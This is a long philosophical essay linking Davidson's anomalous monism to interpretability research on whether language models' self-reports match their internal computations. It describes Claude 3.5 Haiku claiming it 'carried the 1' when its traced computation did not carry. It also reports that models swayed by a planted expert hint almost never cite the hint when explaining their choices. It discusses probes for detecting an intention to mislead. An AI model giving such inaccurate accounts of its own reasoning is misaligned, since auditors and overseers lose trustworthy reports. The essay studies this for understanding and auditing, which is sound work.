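# Whether AI models' reports about themselves can be tied by laws to their internal computations

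## What self-reports, internal computations and lawlike links are

A large language model is a program that continues text. When a user asks why it chose an answer, what it wants or whether it believes what it has just written, it produces a fluent reply. This reply is a self-report, meaning a statement by the model about its own states, reasons, dispositions or processing. The model produces the reply through a long calculation, and its developers can record every number in that calculation. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades over whether laws could connect a person's beliefs and reasons with events in the brain. Researchers who study neural networks now run experiments on a corresponding question about machines, which is whether anything dependable connects a model's self-reports to the calculations that produce them.

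The addition of two small numbers shows how much a model's description of a calculation can differ from the calculation itself. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model runs two lines of computation in parallel rather than adding the columns from right to left. One estimates the size of the sum. Components that respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60 feed a component that represents a sum near 92. The other line computes only the last digit. A component that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 feeds a component for sums that end in 5. Together, the two results give the output 95, which is close to 92 and ends in 5.

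The researchers then asked the model the same sum in ordinary words and, once it had answered, asked how it got there. The model described the method taught in schools, saying it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to make 9. When the researchers traced this answer, they found the same components as before and no carrying. The reply is partly right, since the model does hold something like a memorised table entry for 6 plus 9, but the central step of the school method is missing from its computation. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain sums separately from learning to do them. It learned to explain them by imitating explanations in its training text and to do them through the automatic adjustment of its internal numbers, so its explanation need not match its method.

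### From text to activations and back

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the dominant design for language models. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains how transformers work. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from the others, so the vector for "it" can take up information about the noun it refers to. Another mechanism processes each token's vector separately. The program uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure.

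A model's weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training repeatedly adjusts them, first so that the model predicts the next token of existing text well, and later so that its replies fit curated examples and human preferences. After training, the weights stay fixed. Activations are the numbers that the layers compute while processing a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. When researchers refer to a model's internal state as it answers, they generally mean its activations.

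Researchers can read a model's activations or change them. One way to read them is with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property from the activations alone. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes probes on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, after further training on arithmetic. The probes could recover the last digit of each number being added, but the last digit of the sum was nearly absent from the activations. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. The model may not use it, as Millière and Buckner stress.

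Researchers can get better evidence about causes by changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution, and steering adds a chosen vector. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing the information about singular and plural made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. The Anthropic team gave Haiku a sentence that stopped just before naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. Haiku supplied Austin, and the trace of its computation included components for Texas. When the team suppressed those components and switched on ones for California, Haiku supplied Sacramento.

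Interventions can also mislead. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) looked for the internal trace of a misleading hint that had swayed a model's answers. In the most promising case, a direction in the activations recovered the hint almost perfectly, and editing the activations along it shifted the model's output. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the hint, reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the shift. A network can contain a variable without using it, and an edit can change the output for reasons unrelated to the variable the researcher had in mind.

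The addition trace also needs caution, because it follows the sum through a substitute network rather than through Haiku itself. Single neurons tend to serve many unrelated functions, so Lindsey and colleagues trained the substitute with 30 million simpler units, called features. The trace is therefore a hypothesis about Haiku, which intervention experiments on Haiku can support or undermine. The team estimates that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

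### What is settled and what is open

Every self-report is determined by the model's weights, its input and the random draws used to pick its tokens. If all of these are fixed, the model produces the same words, apart from differences caused by rounding on different machines. In this sense, the report about carrying the one is lawful. Nobody disputes this, but it settles very little, because it is equally true of accurate reports, false reports and nonsense.

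The open question concerns types. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* separates claims about individual events, which philosophers also call tokens (no relation to tokens of text), from claims about kinds of event. It is easy to grant that one particular decision just is one particular physical event. It is much harder to show that decisions of that kind always go with physical events of some one kind. A law to that effect is a bridge law, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* gives its form:

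∀x (x is in M ↔ x is in P)

Here M is a type of mental state and P is a type of physical state. For a language model, M might be the intention to mislead the user and P might be a pattern of activations.

A weaker relation, supervenience, requires only that there be no mental difference without a physical difference. A model could satisfy it without falling under any useful bridge law. If someone listed every activation pattern that ever accompanied an intention to mislead, and joined the entries with "or", the list might match the intention perfectly and still not help identify it in a new case. Davidson allows for this in *Mental Events*, where he says there may be true general statements that relate the mental and the physical and have the logical form of a law, but are not lawlike.

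The P side of the formula is also difficult, because researchers have to decide what counts as a type of internal state. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. The same method can find fewer, coarser features or more, finer ones depending on the experimenter's settings, and they suggest judging a division by how well it serves prediction, intervention and causal understanding. Even addition has competing descriptions. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating the helix with a "Clock" algorithm. Neither description includes carrying, so the choice between them probably does not affect the verdict on Haiku's report. The choice of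 description could affect the verdict on a report of an intention to mislead, because there is no agreed list of steps to look for.

### Three grades of link

The strongest link is a strict law, an exceptionless generalisation in the vocabulary of a closed and complete theory. A theory is closed when nothing it cannot describe interferes with the events it covers. Fundamental physics is the usual example. Rupert (2008), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws, Component Forces, and the Nature of Special-Science Properties*, notes that a law of physics may be irreducibly probabilistic and still count as strict, provided the probabilities never vary. So randomly choosing tokens does not rule out strict laws for language models.

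A hedged law holds only other things being equal. For example, lack of vitamin C causes scurvy and greater demand raises prices, but both generalisations have exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes how people can still use such generalisations to explain, predict and change outcomes. It also records the serious objection that if "other things being equal" means only "except when it fails", the law can't be refuted because it has no content. One reply is that stability is what makes a generalisation a law. On this view, a strict law would hold under any supposition and a hedged law under a limited range of them, so they differ only in degree. A hedged law about a model would then be more useful the wider the range of conditions in which someone has checked it.

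The weakest kind of link is a heuristic generalisation, a rule of thumb that fits the observed cases but gives no assurance about new ones. It differs from a hedged law because it is not lawlike, and counting exceptions won't reveal this difference because hedged laws have them too. The standard account of lawlikeness comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). The instances of a lawlike statement, unlike those of an accidental one, confirm it for cases nobody has examined. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is a reason to expect the next piece to do so. But if one man in a room is a third son, that is no reason to expect the man beside him to be one, even if every man there turns out to be a third son. A lawlike statement also supports counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened had things been different. In Goodman's example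 of an accidental truth, everything in his pocket on a certain day was silver, but it does not follow that a penny would have been silver had he put it there.

If a strict law linked report to process, a model that reported carrying the one would always have carried it. A single counterexample refutes that law, and Haiku's sum is one, because Haiku reported carrying the one but didn't. The arithmetic that turns weights and input into next-token probabilities is much closer to strict, but it is described in terms of multiplication and addition over long lists of numbers, with no term for a method or a reason.

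A hedged law is more plausible, at least for links inside the model. For example, when the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 is active, the model is, other things being equal, more likely to predict a number ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues also found this feature active outside arithmetic exercises. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45, and in a journal citation, where the model had to work out the year of publication from the volume number. They tested a counterfactual by replacing the feature in the citation with the one for 9 plus 9, which changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

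The exceptions can be explained too. When a prompt asks for (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9 by default, but other features mark the sum as an intermediate step, and the model answers 27. So there is a fair case for a hedged law here. But it links an internal state to a role in a calculation, and does not yet cover beliefs, intentions or the model's reports about itself.

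"The model adds the way schoolchildren do" is a heuristic generalisation. It fits every two-digit sum the model gets right, because the school method and the model's own procedure give the same totals, so someone who saw only transcripts would have no reason to reject it. One would expect it to fail on longer numbers, where the school method still works but the model's procedure may not. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, the small Llama model's accuracy still collapsed on sums with more digits than it had trained on, even when its internal number representations were better. Part of the cause may be difficulty representing long numerals, which the probes could not fully separate from a failure to apply the procedure.

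*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) studied larger systems and found that a simple formula predicted how the accuracy of two models would change as the numbers grew longer, but failed completely for a third, Gemini Pro. The paper suggests that this is because Pro uses different algorithms for different lengths. When the prompt made all the models use one specified algorithm and write out the intermediate steps, the formula fitted Pro as well. These results don't show how Haiku does long sums, but they do show that a correct account of how a model adds two-digit numbers may not apply to twelve-digit numbers.

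### Accuracy and grounding

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, distinguishes two requirements for a self-report. Accuracy, which some papers call faithfulness, means that the report matches the state or behaviour it describes. Grounding means that the report causally depends on that state, so if the state had been different, the report would have been different too. Lindsey's example of a report that is accurate but not grounded is a model truthfully describing itself as "a transformer-based language model" because training taught it those words, without inspecting its own architecture.

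Haiku's account of how it did the sum is inaccurate, and its grounding is doubtful too. A model that really did add by carrying, and that had learned to talk about sums from the same textbooks, would presumably give the same account. That account would be accurate but still ungrounded, because the model would have given it however it had done the sum. Checking individual reports against the facts cannot reveal this. To test grounding, a researcher has to change the internal state and see whether the report changes too. Lindsey does this by injecting the activation pattern for a concept and asking the model what it notices.

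### What turns on the answer

The difference matters in practice to an auditor, someone who examines a model before or after its release to find out what it is disposed to do. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence claiming that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their choice, three of the four tested models attributed it to the expert in at most 1.8 percent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent. An auditor who relied on the explanations would almost always have missed the main cause. The hint may still have causally influenced the explanations, since a model could draw on a hint without mentioning it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) addresses the same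 worry, that plausible explanations may bear no relation to the computation behind a decision, and examines whether training can fix this.

How much repair is possible depends on what kind of link exists, and there are four main positions on that. Davidson held that no strict laws connect reasons with physical states, because we attribute reasons by standards of rationality that physics does not share. Others think beliefs and intentions can be identified inside a network. David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the project of working out what a system believes and desires from the algorithm it runs, its computational states and the relevant facts about its surroundings. A third position attributes reasons on the basis of behaviour, so that a model has whatever beliefs and aims make the best sense of what it does, and the internal details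 matter much less. The most deflationary position treats self-reports as learned ways of speaking. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) adopts this position after six frontier models misjudged the ages of writers and then explained their errors, and the model that named the bias most fluently was also the one most subject to it. Some of these positions are compatible. Davidson denied only strict laws, so someone who agrees with him can still look for hedged laws inside a network, or regard most of today's self-reports as imitation.

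## The case that no strict laws connect reasons to physical states

Donald Davidson held that every reason that moves someone to act is a physical event, but that no strict law will ever connect reasons with physical events of any particular kind. He argued for both claims in *Mental Events*, a 1970 paper collected in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

Davidson's argument concerns propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, and whatever depends on them, such as decisions and intentional actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it doesn't cover pains and tickles, because it depends on standards of rationality. It also doesn't cover some of what a language model might report, such as which digits it added first, because that describes a calculation. The argument does apply directly to a report that the model chose option B because an expert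 recommended it, since that report attributes a reason.

### Three principles that seem to conflict

The principle of causal interaction holds that at least some mental events cause physical events or result from them. Davidson's example is the battleship *Bismarck*, which sank because people noticed things, calculated, decided and moved their bodies accordingly. He treated the principle as obvious, but he had argued in 1963 that reasons must be causes to explain actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates that argument with a man who moves his hand. He wants to swat a fly, relieve a cramp and wave in greeting, and any of these aims would give him a reason to move it. If he moved his hand only because of the cramp, that aim differs from the others in having caused the movement. Similarly, a model's self-report can include a consideration that would justify its answer when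 something else produced it.

According to the cause-law principle, whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the pair. According to the anomalism principle, there are no strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events. These principles look incompatible. If rain causes someone to believe that it is raining, the first principle implies a strict law of the form P → M, linking a kind of physical event to a kind of belief, but the second rules out such a law.

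Davidson answers that causation holds between particular events however we describe them, while laws apply to events only under certain descriptions. Suppose a bomb brings down a bridge, and the explosion is the day's most newsworthy event. Then the day's most newsworthy event caused the collapse, but no law of engineering is stated in terms of newsworthiness. Similarly, a decision can cause an arm to rise even though the strict law covering the two events doesn't contain the term "decision".

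The law can't be stated in purely mental terms, because injuries, drugs and loud noises affect the mind from outside, so the mental is not a closed system. If anomalism is right, the law can't combine mental and physical terms either. Davidson concludes that it must be physical. The decision therefore has a physical description, which is all he means by calling an event physical.

Davidson called this position anomalous monism. It is monism because the mental events in question are physical events, and anomalous because no strict laws cover those events when they are described in mental terms. Earlier defenders of mind–brain identity had expected to support their view with correlations between types of mental state and types of brain state. Davidson instead used the absence of strict laws connecting the types as a premise in arguing that particular mental events are physical events.

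At a conference in 1971, Robin Attfield objected that Davidson's position contradicts itself. If someone's perceiving a fly is the same event as a change in their brain, and a law connects that change with its cause, then the law surely connects the perceiving with its cause. Davidson replied that this is like arguing that Jones must believe Scott wrote *Waverley*, because Jones believes that the author of *Waverley* wrote it and Scott is the author. Replacing one name or description with another for the same thing can make a true statement about someone's beliefs false, and it can do the same to a statement that a law connects two events.

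Davidson added that the mental supervenes on the physical. To show that supervenience does not entail reduction, he borrowed a result of the logician Alfred Tarski. In a consistent language rich enough to describe its own sentences, each true sentence can be uniquely described in terms of its symbols and their order, but no predicate built from those terms, however complicated, applies to all and only the true sentences. Similarly, physical vocabulary might be able to pick out each individual intention to deceive but have no predicate that applies to all and only such intentions. Davidson warned against pressing the comparison too far, because he had no proof like Tarski's.

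### Why rationality stands in the way

The argument for anomalism begins with what makes a generalisation lawlike. Goodman invented the predicate "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is grue, but that is no reason to expect emeralds examined later to be blue. Goodman thought the problem was the predicate itself, but Davidson thought it was the pairing of "grue" with "emerald", and that "grue" could appear in a law with an equally odd partner. Call something an emerire if it is an emerald examined before that time or a sapphire not examined before it. "All emerires are grue" then follows from the laws that emeralds are green and sapphires are blue, and Davidson saw no reason to deny that it is lawlike too. He concluded that the predicates in a law must suit one another, that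 we know whether they do before we collect the evidence, and that mental and physical predicates do not.

He qualified this immediately. Finding that emeralds examined today are green gives no support to the claim that later ones will be grue, but if a kind of mental event has usually accompanied a kind of physical event, that is often good reason to expect it to do so about as often in future. He denied that anyone could keep making such a generalisation more precise without limit while using only its own terms. A generalisation is homonomic if its successes give reason to think that adding conditions in the same vocabulary would improve it, and heteronomic if they give reason to think that there is an exact law at work which can be stated only in a different vocabulary.

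Physicists applying a law about bodies falling in a vacuum can check for air beforehand and know what allowance to make for it. Davidson contrasts this with the truism that a man who wants to eat an acorn omelette generally will, if he has the opportunity and no other desire overrides. The only way to tell whether another desire will override is to see whether it does. But Davidson thinks most everyday knowledge and most science are heteronomic too, so being heteronomic cannot be all that is special about generalizations about the mind.

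What he thought special was the principle that holds mental concepts together. He approached it through the measurement of length. Let L(x, y) mean that x is longer than y. Measurement requires that

L(x, y) and L(y, z) → L(x, z)

Suppose we use an observable test for whether one rod is longer than another, such as whether it projects beyond the other when they lie side by side. Someone then finds three rods such that a passes the test against b, b against c, and c against a. These results conflict with the principle that "longer than" is transitive. One could give up the principle, but then the idea of length would have no content. One could instead reject the test, or say that the rods were not rigid. Davidson argues that the principle is partly constitutive of length, meaning that nobody can consistently rank anything by length unless the principle holds without exception.

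Rationality plays a similar role for beliefs and desires, although Davidson required people to have only a large degree of it. In experiments with Merrill Carlsmith, he offered people every possible pair from a small set of options, repeatedly over several sessions, and deferred all payment to the end. At first some people chose in circles, taking a over b, b over c and c over a. The circles gradually faded, and after six sessions everyone was almost perfectly consistent. When the experimenters pooled each person's choices and treated the option they usually chose from each pair as the one they preferred, almost no circles remained. Davidson thought this showed how easily an observer can find a rational pattern in behaviour by treating the exceptions as slips of perception or execution. He also thought observers have to do something like this, because it is unclear what it would mean for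 someone to have circular preferences without changing their mind.

Beliefs also depend on one another. A behaviourist might say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he answers "Yes" when asked. But that works only if he understands English, intends to answer and takes the sounds as a question, and adding each of these conditions brings in another mental term. An interpreter therefore has to attribute many attitudes together, looking for a pattern that makes the person largely consistent and largely right about the world, and must be ready to revise earlier attributions as new evidence appears. Davidson followed Quine in calling this charity, though he thought it unavoidable. Interpreters have to judge consistency and truth by their own standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* accordingly treats his defence of mental causation as a question of method,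 about how far our own, perhaps parochial, ideas of rational behaviour must guide us when we explain other people.

Physics has constitutive principles too, but none of them requires a neuron's next state to be reasonable given its last one. A proposed law might be that anyone in brain state B believes the bank is open. But suppose a woman in state B walks past the bank, tells her friends it is shut and arranges to borrow cash. The law would imply that she believes the bank is open, despite all the other evidence that she does not. Keeping the law whatever she did would, in Davidson's phrase, be "changing the subject", because "believes" would no longer be connected with what makes sense of people.

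The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* reviews the possible grounds for denying that strict laws connect reasons to physical states, and finds several too weak. The dependence of beliefs on one another cannot be enough, because all systems of measurement are holistic in that sense, as Davidson later acknowledged. The indeterminacy of interpretation, Quine's thesis that several attributions can fit the physical facts equally well, cannot be enough either, because a law could mention whatever the rival attributions have in common.

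The remaining basis for the case is the standard of rationality, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim tried to turn into a tighter argument in 1985. He reasoned that principles of rationality hold necessarily, while physical laws might have been otherwise. Strict bridge laws would let us derive either from the other, so a contingent fact would explain a necessary one. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Kim's argument needs strict principles leading from some beliefs to others. Davidson rejected those too, and people do fail to draw obvious conclusions.

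The argument does not rule out a physical property that happens to be present whenever the best interpretation attributes a certain belief. Davidson conceded this, but claimed that if we stumbled on such a generalisation "we would have no reason to believe it more than roughly true". I think this claim about evidence is the strongest part of the argument, because correlations alone could not justify keeping a bridge law when it conflicted with an otherwise convincing interpretation.

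### Reasons that cause in the wrong way

A reason can cause an action without being the reason for which the person acted. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), Davidson describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. He knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The want and the belief so unnerve him that his hands slip. They would have justified letting go, and they caused it, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

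The deviation can also lie outside the agent. In an example Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that the events must at least roughly follow the plan in the agent's reasoning. This may handle the pig case, but it doesn't help with the climber, where the problem is how the attitudes themselves caused the movement. Adding that the attitudes must work through a process of reasoning brings back the notion of a good reason, which the analysis was meant to explain. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action.

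Davidson despaired of specifying how a belief and desire must cause an action for them to be the reasons it was done. If someone could specify this fully, then plugging in a particular belief, a particular desire and the required conditions would yield a strict law predicting a bodily movement. A complete solution to the problem of deviant chains would therefore refute anomalism. The lack of a solution so far gives Davidson some support, though less than a proof of impossibility would.

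The same problem arises with the misleading hints in Eftekharizadeh's experiments. Adding the sentence about an expert caused the models' answers to change. The model may have done something like deferring, giving weight to the expert's authority, or it may have been more likely to repeat an option simply because the sentence mentioned it. Only deference would make "because the expert said so" a true statement of the model's reason. An experimenter could replace the expert with someone described as a fool, or mention the option without recommending it, and the results would favour one account or the other. But deciding which pattern of results counts as deference already requires interpretation.

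### An artificial man and a thinking computer

In *The Material Mind* (1973), Davidson imagines that scientists understand the brain completely in physical terms, that quantum indeterminacy makes no difference to its workings, and that it operates much like a computer. The scientists then build a man, called Art, from water and other common materials. Art is physically indistinguishable from a human being and behaves like one, and his makers can explain every movement he makes.

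Davidson concludes that even Art's makers have to interpret him as they would interpret a man to find out what he believes. He does not conclude that Art has no mind. Leaving aside where Art came from, he thinks the case for calling Art's actions voluntary is as good as the case for anybody's.

Even if Art's makers discovered exactly which patterns of light and sound dispose him to say "That's a whale", they still would not know what he means by it. Whether he would withdraw the word on learning that the creature was not a mammal depends on what he means by "mammal", and so on through the rest of his vocabulary. Davidson concludes that no fixed part of Art's brain can simply stand for the criteria for applying a word. He grants that the makers can take Art apart and work out what he would do in fully specified circumstances, whereas people studying a human would need an experiment, but he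 calls this shortcut unimportant.

The inside of the machine still matters. If Art turned out to contain a radio receiver through which someone else directed his movements, we would stop attributing thoughts to him. Internal evidence can therefore overturn an interpretation that fits all the behaviour, even though it cannot supply one by itself.

Davidson wrote about machines again in two 1990 essays, *Turing's Test* and *Representation and Interpretation*. He saw no reason in principle why an artificial object could not think. He held that the material makes no difference, and wrote that learning the philosopher Daniel Dennett was made of silicon chips would not change his mind about Dennett's mental powers. But he set two demanding conditions for an object to count as thinking.

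One condition is that a computer would need a great many beliefs to have even one. A computer that supplies the departure time of a flight from Turin to London does not know when the flight leaves, because it does not know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Current language models come much closer to meeting this condition than the computers Davidson knew, at least in the range of questions they can answer.

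The other condition is an appropriate causal history. A thought about dogs, for example, must trace back to dogs in the right way, and a programmer's knowledge of dogs may not be enough to give a machine such thoughts. It is unclear whether a model trained on text that dog owners wrote would meet this condition. Davidson said he was unsure exactly what history different kinds of thought require. *Davidson on turing* rejects the reasoning as fallacious but grants that a causal link to an object is sometimes part of a person's concept of it.

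The historical condition is hard to reconcile with the example of Art. A newly assembled Art would have met no dogs, so by the 1990 standard he would not yet have thoughts about them, however well he talked. Davidson accepted a similar consequence for a molecule-by-molecule double of himself that lightning might create in a swamp. The double would seem to recognise Davidson's friends but would have no thoughts. Since the double matches Davidson internally, supervenience can hold only if an object's physical characteristics include its past. For a language model, this would mean that weights and activations alone do not fix what it believes, so the physical side of any bridge law would have to include how the weights came about.

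Davidson also argued that someone who knows a computer's program does not thereby know its thoughts, because the program specifies operations on symbols but not what the symbols represent to the machine. Even if a designer intended certain elements to work like thoughts, he argued, that intention would not establish that they did. With a trained network, there is usually no such intention, since nobody assigned meanings to the individual weights.

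### A trained network as a test case

A language model with fixed weights comes close to the situation Davidson imagined, because researchers can record its every activation, rerun it from the same state and change one number at a time. This access does not necessarily make his argument obsolete.

The cause-law principle asserts that causes everywhere fall under strict laws. A network is a favourable case for the principle, because its arithmetic determines its output once the random draws are fixed. But the arithmetic is not a strict law in Davidson's sense, because a faulty chip can change a number, and describing the network as a series of multiplications does not account for such faults. The closed theory, if there is one, is still physics. One orderly machine also does not show that the principle holds for all causes.

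The interaction principle applies only if the model has mental events. Without beliefs or intentions, a bridge law would have nothing to connect to physical states, and anomalism would be irrelevant. If the model does have them, intervening on it is an unusually direct way to find out what they cause.

The anomalism principle would still apply if researchers could inspect a model completely, because Davidson assumed complete inspection in the case of Art. To train a probe to detect an intention to mislead, for example, researchers need examples labelled as deliberately misleading or not. They assign the labels by considering what the model was told, what it said elsewhere and what its answer would achieve, or they instruct the model to mislead and assume that the instruction worked. Either way, they are interpreting the model. If the probe later fires when every other sign points to an honest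 mistake, researchers cannot tell from the activations alone whether the probe or the interpretation is wrong. This illustrates Davidson's claim that mental and physical descriptions depend on different evidence.

Exact reruns remove one of Davidson's practical obstacles. He found that asking people to choose changed their later choices, so the test disturbed what he wanted to measure. Researchers can put the same question to a model thousands of times, each time from the same state. Davidson also held that interpreting one remark requires knowing what the speaker would say in many situations that never arise. Researchers can create many of those situations for a model, so they should be able to rule out far more interpretations than anyone can for a human being. But they will still have to decide whether a model that changes its answer when the wording changes has an unstable belief, a stable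 belief that it sometimes fails to express, or no belief on the matter.

Davidson's distinction between laws and mere lists is also harder to maintain for a fixed network. If the network's inputs have a maximum length, only finitely many inputs are possible. Someone with unlimited time could list every activation pattern the model could compute and mark those in which the best interpretation attributes an intention to mislead. This list would cover possible cases as well as actual ones, so unlike Goodman's generalization about silver coins, it would support claims about what would have happened with a different prompt. It would have no exceptions if interpretation gave a definite result in every case.

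Davidson could still deny that such a list was a law, because he also required a law's instances to support it, and one entry in the list need not give any reason to expect the next. An auditor could not use the list either, because completing it would require interpreting every case first. But the example suggests that Davidson's argument counts against our knowing a strict link and extending it to new cases, more than against the link's existence.

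### Kim's charge that reasons become idle

Kim, one of Davidson's most persistent critics, argued in *The Myth of Nonreductive Materialism* (1989) that anomalous monism leads to epiphenomenalism about mental properties, the view that they accompany causes but contribute nothing to the effects. On Davidson's view, events cause one another by falling under strict laws, and only their physical properties figure in those laws. Kim argued that one could therefore redistribute the mental properties among events, or remove them, without changing any causal relation.

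Davidson replied in *Thinking Causes* (1993) that the charge misunderstands causation. He held that events cause other events however we describe them. He thought it made no sense to say that an event causes something in virtue of one of its descriptions, so on his view physical properties have no privilege over mental ones. He also appealed to supervenience, the thesis that a mental difference always requires a physical one. If the thesis is true, the shuffling that Kim imagined is impossible, and any mental difference comes with a physical difference, which can change what an event causes.

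Kim answered with a dilemma. If supervenience only compares events within the actual world, it does not show that the mental depends on the physical. If it holds in every possible world, it guarantees exceptionless links from complete physical conditions to mental ones, and these look very much like the laws Davidson denied. The list of activation patterns suggests a way to avoid both problems, because a link can be exceptionless, and even necessary, without being confirmed by its instances.

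Kim's objection also creates a problem for his own side. Like reasons, the component in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to sums ending in 5 is not part of the vocabulary of fundamental physics. If only properties in strict laws make a causal difference, then that component's role in addition makes no difference, and neither do genes or interest rates. Most people would reject the premise before accepting that conclusion.

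Davidson's reply may show that a belief, being a physical event, causes a report, but a grounded report must also vary with the belief. An activation pattern might be the model's belief that the expert is right, yet cause the model to mention the expert through some feature of the pattern unrelated to that belief. Well-tested counterfactuals can rule this out, but identifying the belief with a particular physical event cannot.

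### Fodor's hedged laws and Lewis's identities

Jerry Fodor agreed that bridge laws would fail but gave a different reason. In *Special Sciences* (1974), he considered Gresham's law, the economic generalisation that bad money drives out good. This generalisation may be informative even though the things people have paid with, such as strings of shells, banknotes and signed cheques, have nothing physically interesting in common. Money illustrates multiple realisability, the possibility that physically different states play the same higher-level role. If money or belief corresponds only to a long and varied list of physical conditions, physics will have no law about the list, but economics or psychology can still have its own laws, with exceptions that lower-level sciences can explain.

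In *The Material Mind*, Davidson rejected the argument that action has no physical counterpart because there are endless ways to perform the same action, such as greeting a woman by bowing, winking or whistling. He called the point "fatuous" because things that fall under any predicate differ in endless ways. For example, there are endless ways to acquire a positive charge.

Multiple realisability makes it hard to apply a bridge law from one model to another, or from short sums to long ones if a model changes its method with length. It doesn't rule out an exact law for a single model with fixed weights, provided that the model realises the attitude in only one way. Davidson's argument applies even in that case, because it depends on how anyone attributes attitudes.

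In *Making Mind Matter More* (1989), Fodor also defended hedged laws as genuine laws that can make mental properties causally responsible for behaviour. He and Davidson were closer on this point than their reputations suggest, since Davidson had always allowed rough generalisations that support predictions, and in *Thinking Causes* he used them to show that mental properties matter to explanation. They still disagreed about whether psychology is a special science like any other. Fodor thought it was, with hedges like those of geology. Davidson agreed that geology may in practice be less precise than the study of perception, and said he did not know how to show that biology's concepts resist reduction. But he thought only psychology has to ask what counts as a good reason.

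David Lewis offered the most direct challenge, because he accepted identities between types. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), he reasoned that the concept of a mental state such as pain is the concept of whatever state occupies a certain causal role. If science discovers which physical state occupies that role, the identity follows from the definition and the discovery, so no one has to postulate it as an extra law. Mental states also depend on one another, so Lewis defined them all at once, through their relations to stimuli, behaviour and each other. To allow for multiple realisability, he restricted the identities to kinds of creature. Pain might be one physical state in humans and the inflation of cavities in the feet in Martians.

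Davidson noted in *Mental Events* that Lewis took events to be universals, which can occur many times, so identifying two of them amounts to asserting a correlation. Davidson took each event to occur only once. They also disagreed on substance. Lewis thought that everyday platitudes about belief and desire define roles that physical states could occupy, even if the states fit the roles only approximately. Davidson's deviant chains are a reason to doubt that these roles can be fully stated in causal terms, and his standard of rationality gives reason to think that an interpreter might have to overrule any proposed identity.

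Lewis can reply that we first find the state that best fits the role in a given population, and then treat an occasional misfit as a person whose state is behaving abnormally. This policy is coherent, and scientists do something similar when they redefine a disease by its cause. The two of them disagreed about whether the redefined word would still mean "belief", and discovering more about the mechanism will not decide that. Lewis's later account of how to work out a person's attitudes from the physical facts relied heavily on charity, and Chalmers has taken up that account as a model for interpreting AI systems.

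### What anomalism forbids and what it permits

If anomalism is true, there is no strict law of the form "a model intends to mislead if and only if its activations have property P", nor one that runs in only one direction. So no reading of the activations could guarantee that a model has a particular intention, and no stated reason could guarantee a particular computation. An auditor who defines deception as whatever a detector flags has adopted a new concept, which may be useful but needs its own justification.

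Davidson's argument permits hedged laws connecting activations with beliefs, intentions and reports. Such a law could say that when a certain direction in a model's activations is strong, the model will, other things being equal, act to create a false belief and admit this when asked. Researchers could test the law on new prompts and tasks, intervene on the direction and describe some of the conditions in which the law fails. The argument sets no upper limit on how often the law could be right, but it does imply that the law can't settle every case alone. When a dependable detector based on the direction conflicts with a dependable interpretation of everything else the model does, researchers have to weigh one against the other.

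## The case that beliefs and intentions can be identified inside a network

Davidson's argument allows reliable but imperfect links between a model's activations and its attitudes, and several philosophers and computer scientists are now looking for them. Chalmers calls this project propositional interpretability in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Its long-term goal is thought logging, a running record of a system's beliefs, desires and other propositional attitudes.

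Chalmers gives a sample log for a chess program. It records the program's goal of winning, its judgment with a confidence of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, its adoption of that move as a goal, and the move itself. Chalmers uses the term "reason logging" for also linking each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial part in forming it. An auditor could then compare the reason a model gave for its answer with the reason in the log.

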